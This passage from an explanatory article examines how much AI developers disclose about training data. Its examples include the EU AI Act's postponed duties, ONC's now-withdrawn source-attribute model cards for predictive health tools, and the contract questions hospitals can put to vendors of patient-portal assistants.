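The Act's rules most relevant to fitness apply to *high-risk* systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. Their training data must be relevant to the intended purpose and sufficiently representative, taking account of the setting in which people will use the system. Deployers must receive relevant information about the data where appropriate. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It left model developers' duties under Article 53 in place. The Commission has been able to enforce those since August 2026, although developers of models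 released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, is challenging California's law in court. It argues that the law forces companies to give up trade secrets and compels them to speak. A district court declined to suspend the law, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit heard arguments in November 2026. The ruling will matter more to authors and competitors than to the hospital, because a developer can write a high-level summary without including anything that would change the pharmacists' tests.

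### Two descriptions side by side

How much a description helps depends on what the developer chooses to include, as two from 2025 show. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the training data in a short paragraph that lists three kinds of source: public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or created. OpenAI says it filtered the data for quality and to reduce personal information. The paragraph doesn't give the data's amounts, languages or subjects, though OpenAI gives a cutoff date elsewhere.

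Hugging Face's description of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, names the pretraining datasets and gives their proportions at each stage. Pretraining used about 11 trillion tokens. Between the first stage and the last, the share of web pages fell from 85% to 63%, while code rose from 12% to 24% and mathematics from 3% to 13%. The model's six main languages are all European.

The pharmacists would know from the second description that questions in Vietnamese need extra testing or a different model. They still wouldn't know how much of the text is medical, but most of the named datasets are public, so an analyst could download them and count the pages that mention a blood thinner. With GPT-5, the pharmacists could only guess. Even so, a current commercial assistant would probably answer patients' questions far more accurately than a model as small as SmolLM3.

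### The US label for predictive tools

US hospitals are entitled to information much closer to what a deployer needs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for health-record software. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, suppliers of certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called *source attributes*. People often call this set of facts a model card.

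| Group of source attributes | Number | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding, and what the tool's output means |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users, and role in decisions |
| Cautions | 2 | Unsuitable uses, known risks and limits |
| Development data and inputs | 4 | Which patients the training data included, whom it represents, certain inputs, and its relevance to the intended setting |
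| Fairness | 2 | How the developer tried to prevent and reduce bias |
| Outside validation | 4 | Where, by whom, on which patients and how |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in the developer's data and elsewhere, and any studies of outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | Checks over time, including on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates and corrects the tool |

Only four of the 31 attributes are about the training data and inputs, but they are well chosen. A hospital that mostly treats older rural patients could compare its patients with those in the data. The developer also had to describe how the data was relevant to the setting where hospitals would use the tool. An attribute from another group, about what the output means, would have alerted a careful buyer that the risk score predicted cost instead of illness.

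Developers could mark some of the label's attributes as unavailable, including all four on outside validation. They also had to provide the label only for tools that came as part of certified software, according to the law firm Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Most hospitals with a patient chatbot got it entirely from other sources, so the requirement would not have covered it.

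ONC has withdrawn the requirement through its HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises 7. One of the revisions ends the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Until then, a hospital can still collect and save the cards for the tools it uses.

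The rule itself, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the cuts as the removal of "burdensome and unnecessary requirements". ONC expects the cuts to give developers more time for providers' needs, and expects lower barriers to certification to increase competition and choice. According to the healthcare blog Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's reasons for cutting the label were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal nondiscrimination rule. The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes that the proposal had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The health department expects the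 whole rule, not just the removal of the label, to save $1.55 billion.

Most commenters opposed the removal. Nonalgorithmic reports that some thought ONC had the wrong reader in mind. They argued that a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams are the ones who need the cards, and that bedside clinicians were never the main audience.

ONC's observation and this reply can both be right. A nurse answering a sepsis alert at night has no use for a list of inclusion criteria, but a committee choosing between two sepsis tools might read it closely. How often clinicians open a card is therefore weak evidence of its value to buyers. How often a card changed a purchase or a local test would be better evidence. ONC could also have ended the display inside the software, which was probably a large part of the cost, and still required suppliers to give buyers the same facts in a document.

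Leaving the matter to other regulators also has a drawback. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The remaining federal protection for those tools is the nondiscrimination rule, which doesn't cover a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

By contrast, ONC kept all 13 privacy and security criteria it had proposed to remove, after providers objected that they would have to verify the features themselves. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they had the least power to get such features into a contract, according to an investor newsletter (Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*). The same worry applies to facts about training data, which are even harder for a buyer to verify than security features.

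### Whether a deployer can check the documents

Some claims in these documents are much easier to test than others. A hospital can check accuracy claims against its own patients, as hospitals did with Epic's sepsis score. It can test a stated cutoff date by asking the model about drug warnings that changed on known dates, and it can compare a claim about the languages in the training data with rough estimates from the tokenizer.

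Claims that something is absent from the data are harder to check. If the developer states that the training data includes no patient records, the hospital could refute this by finding that the model recites a clinic letter, but no test the hospital can run would confirm it. The hospital also could not confirm that a list of sources is complete.

Regulators fill only part of this gap. The EU's AI Office can ask for a developer's technical documentation, but under the Act it isn't expected to check each work in the training data for copyright. The transparency index and the study of Hugging Face's model cards both measured only whether information was there, not whether it was true.

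Documentation can also be incomplete even when the developer is honest. SmolLM3's, for example, doesn't fully describe Llama 3's role in selecting the model's training data. A developer can't disclose what it never recorded, and it may have bought data or used public datasets whose makers kept poor records.

Records of how a tool behaves are often easier to check than descriptions of its training data. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records from the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share approved rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Without seeing the training data, we can therefore calculate that clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved, or 58%.

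### What to ask for in a contract

With the federal requirement gone, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. This works well for a risk score, but some of the attributes make little sense for a portal assistant built on a general-purpose model, because nobody selected a patient population to train it. For such an assistant, the hospital would do better to ask for facts that would change how it tests the assistant.

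| What the supplier should state | What the hospital would do with the answer | How it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Latest date of the medical sources | Add questions about newer warnings, or supply current leaflets | Questions about dated changes |
| Share of text in each language patients use | Add questions in scarce languages | Rough estimates from the tokenizer |
| Filters that affect text on drugs, poisons or self-harm | Add overdose questions | Only indirectly, from the answers |
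| Overlap with the exams it advertises | Discount those scores | New questions of similar difficulty |
| Other models that wrote or filtered training text | Avoid a second model with the same ancestry | Comparing the two models' errors |
| For a risk score, the outcome it predicts and the patients in the data | Compare both with its own patients | Rerunning the score against health records |

The developer can answer all of these questions without handing over any training text, and several need only a sentence or a number. A developer that still regards the filters or the mix of languages as a trade secret might agree to answer in confidence or let an independent auditor confirm the answer.

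The contract should let the portal's vendor answer "unknown" but not leave an answer blank. If the vendor doesn't know what the model's developer filtered out, the pharmacists need to know that so they can test for the gap instead of assuming somebody has dealt with it. The vendor should also have to pass on all the documentation it receives from the developer, and tell the hospital if any of it turns out to be wrong.

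A *warranty*, a promise for which the supplier is liable, gives the supplier a reason to check its answers. It works best for facts that the supplier controls, such as the outcome that a risk score predicts or a promise not to train on the hospital's messages. The supplier may refuse to warrant a claim about trillions of tokens that a different company collected, or may warrant it with no way to know whether it is true. Compensation after a breach also would not undo the harm to a patient who had received the wrong dose.

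Small hospitals may be unable to negotiate any of this alone. They could join other hospitals in sending every vendor the same questions, which would also make the answers comparable. If a vendor declines to answer, the hospital can still buy the tool, but it should budget for more testing, because the answers would have helped it narrow down which topics, languages and patient groups to test.
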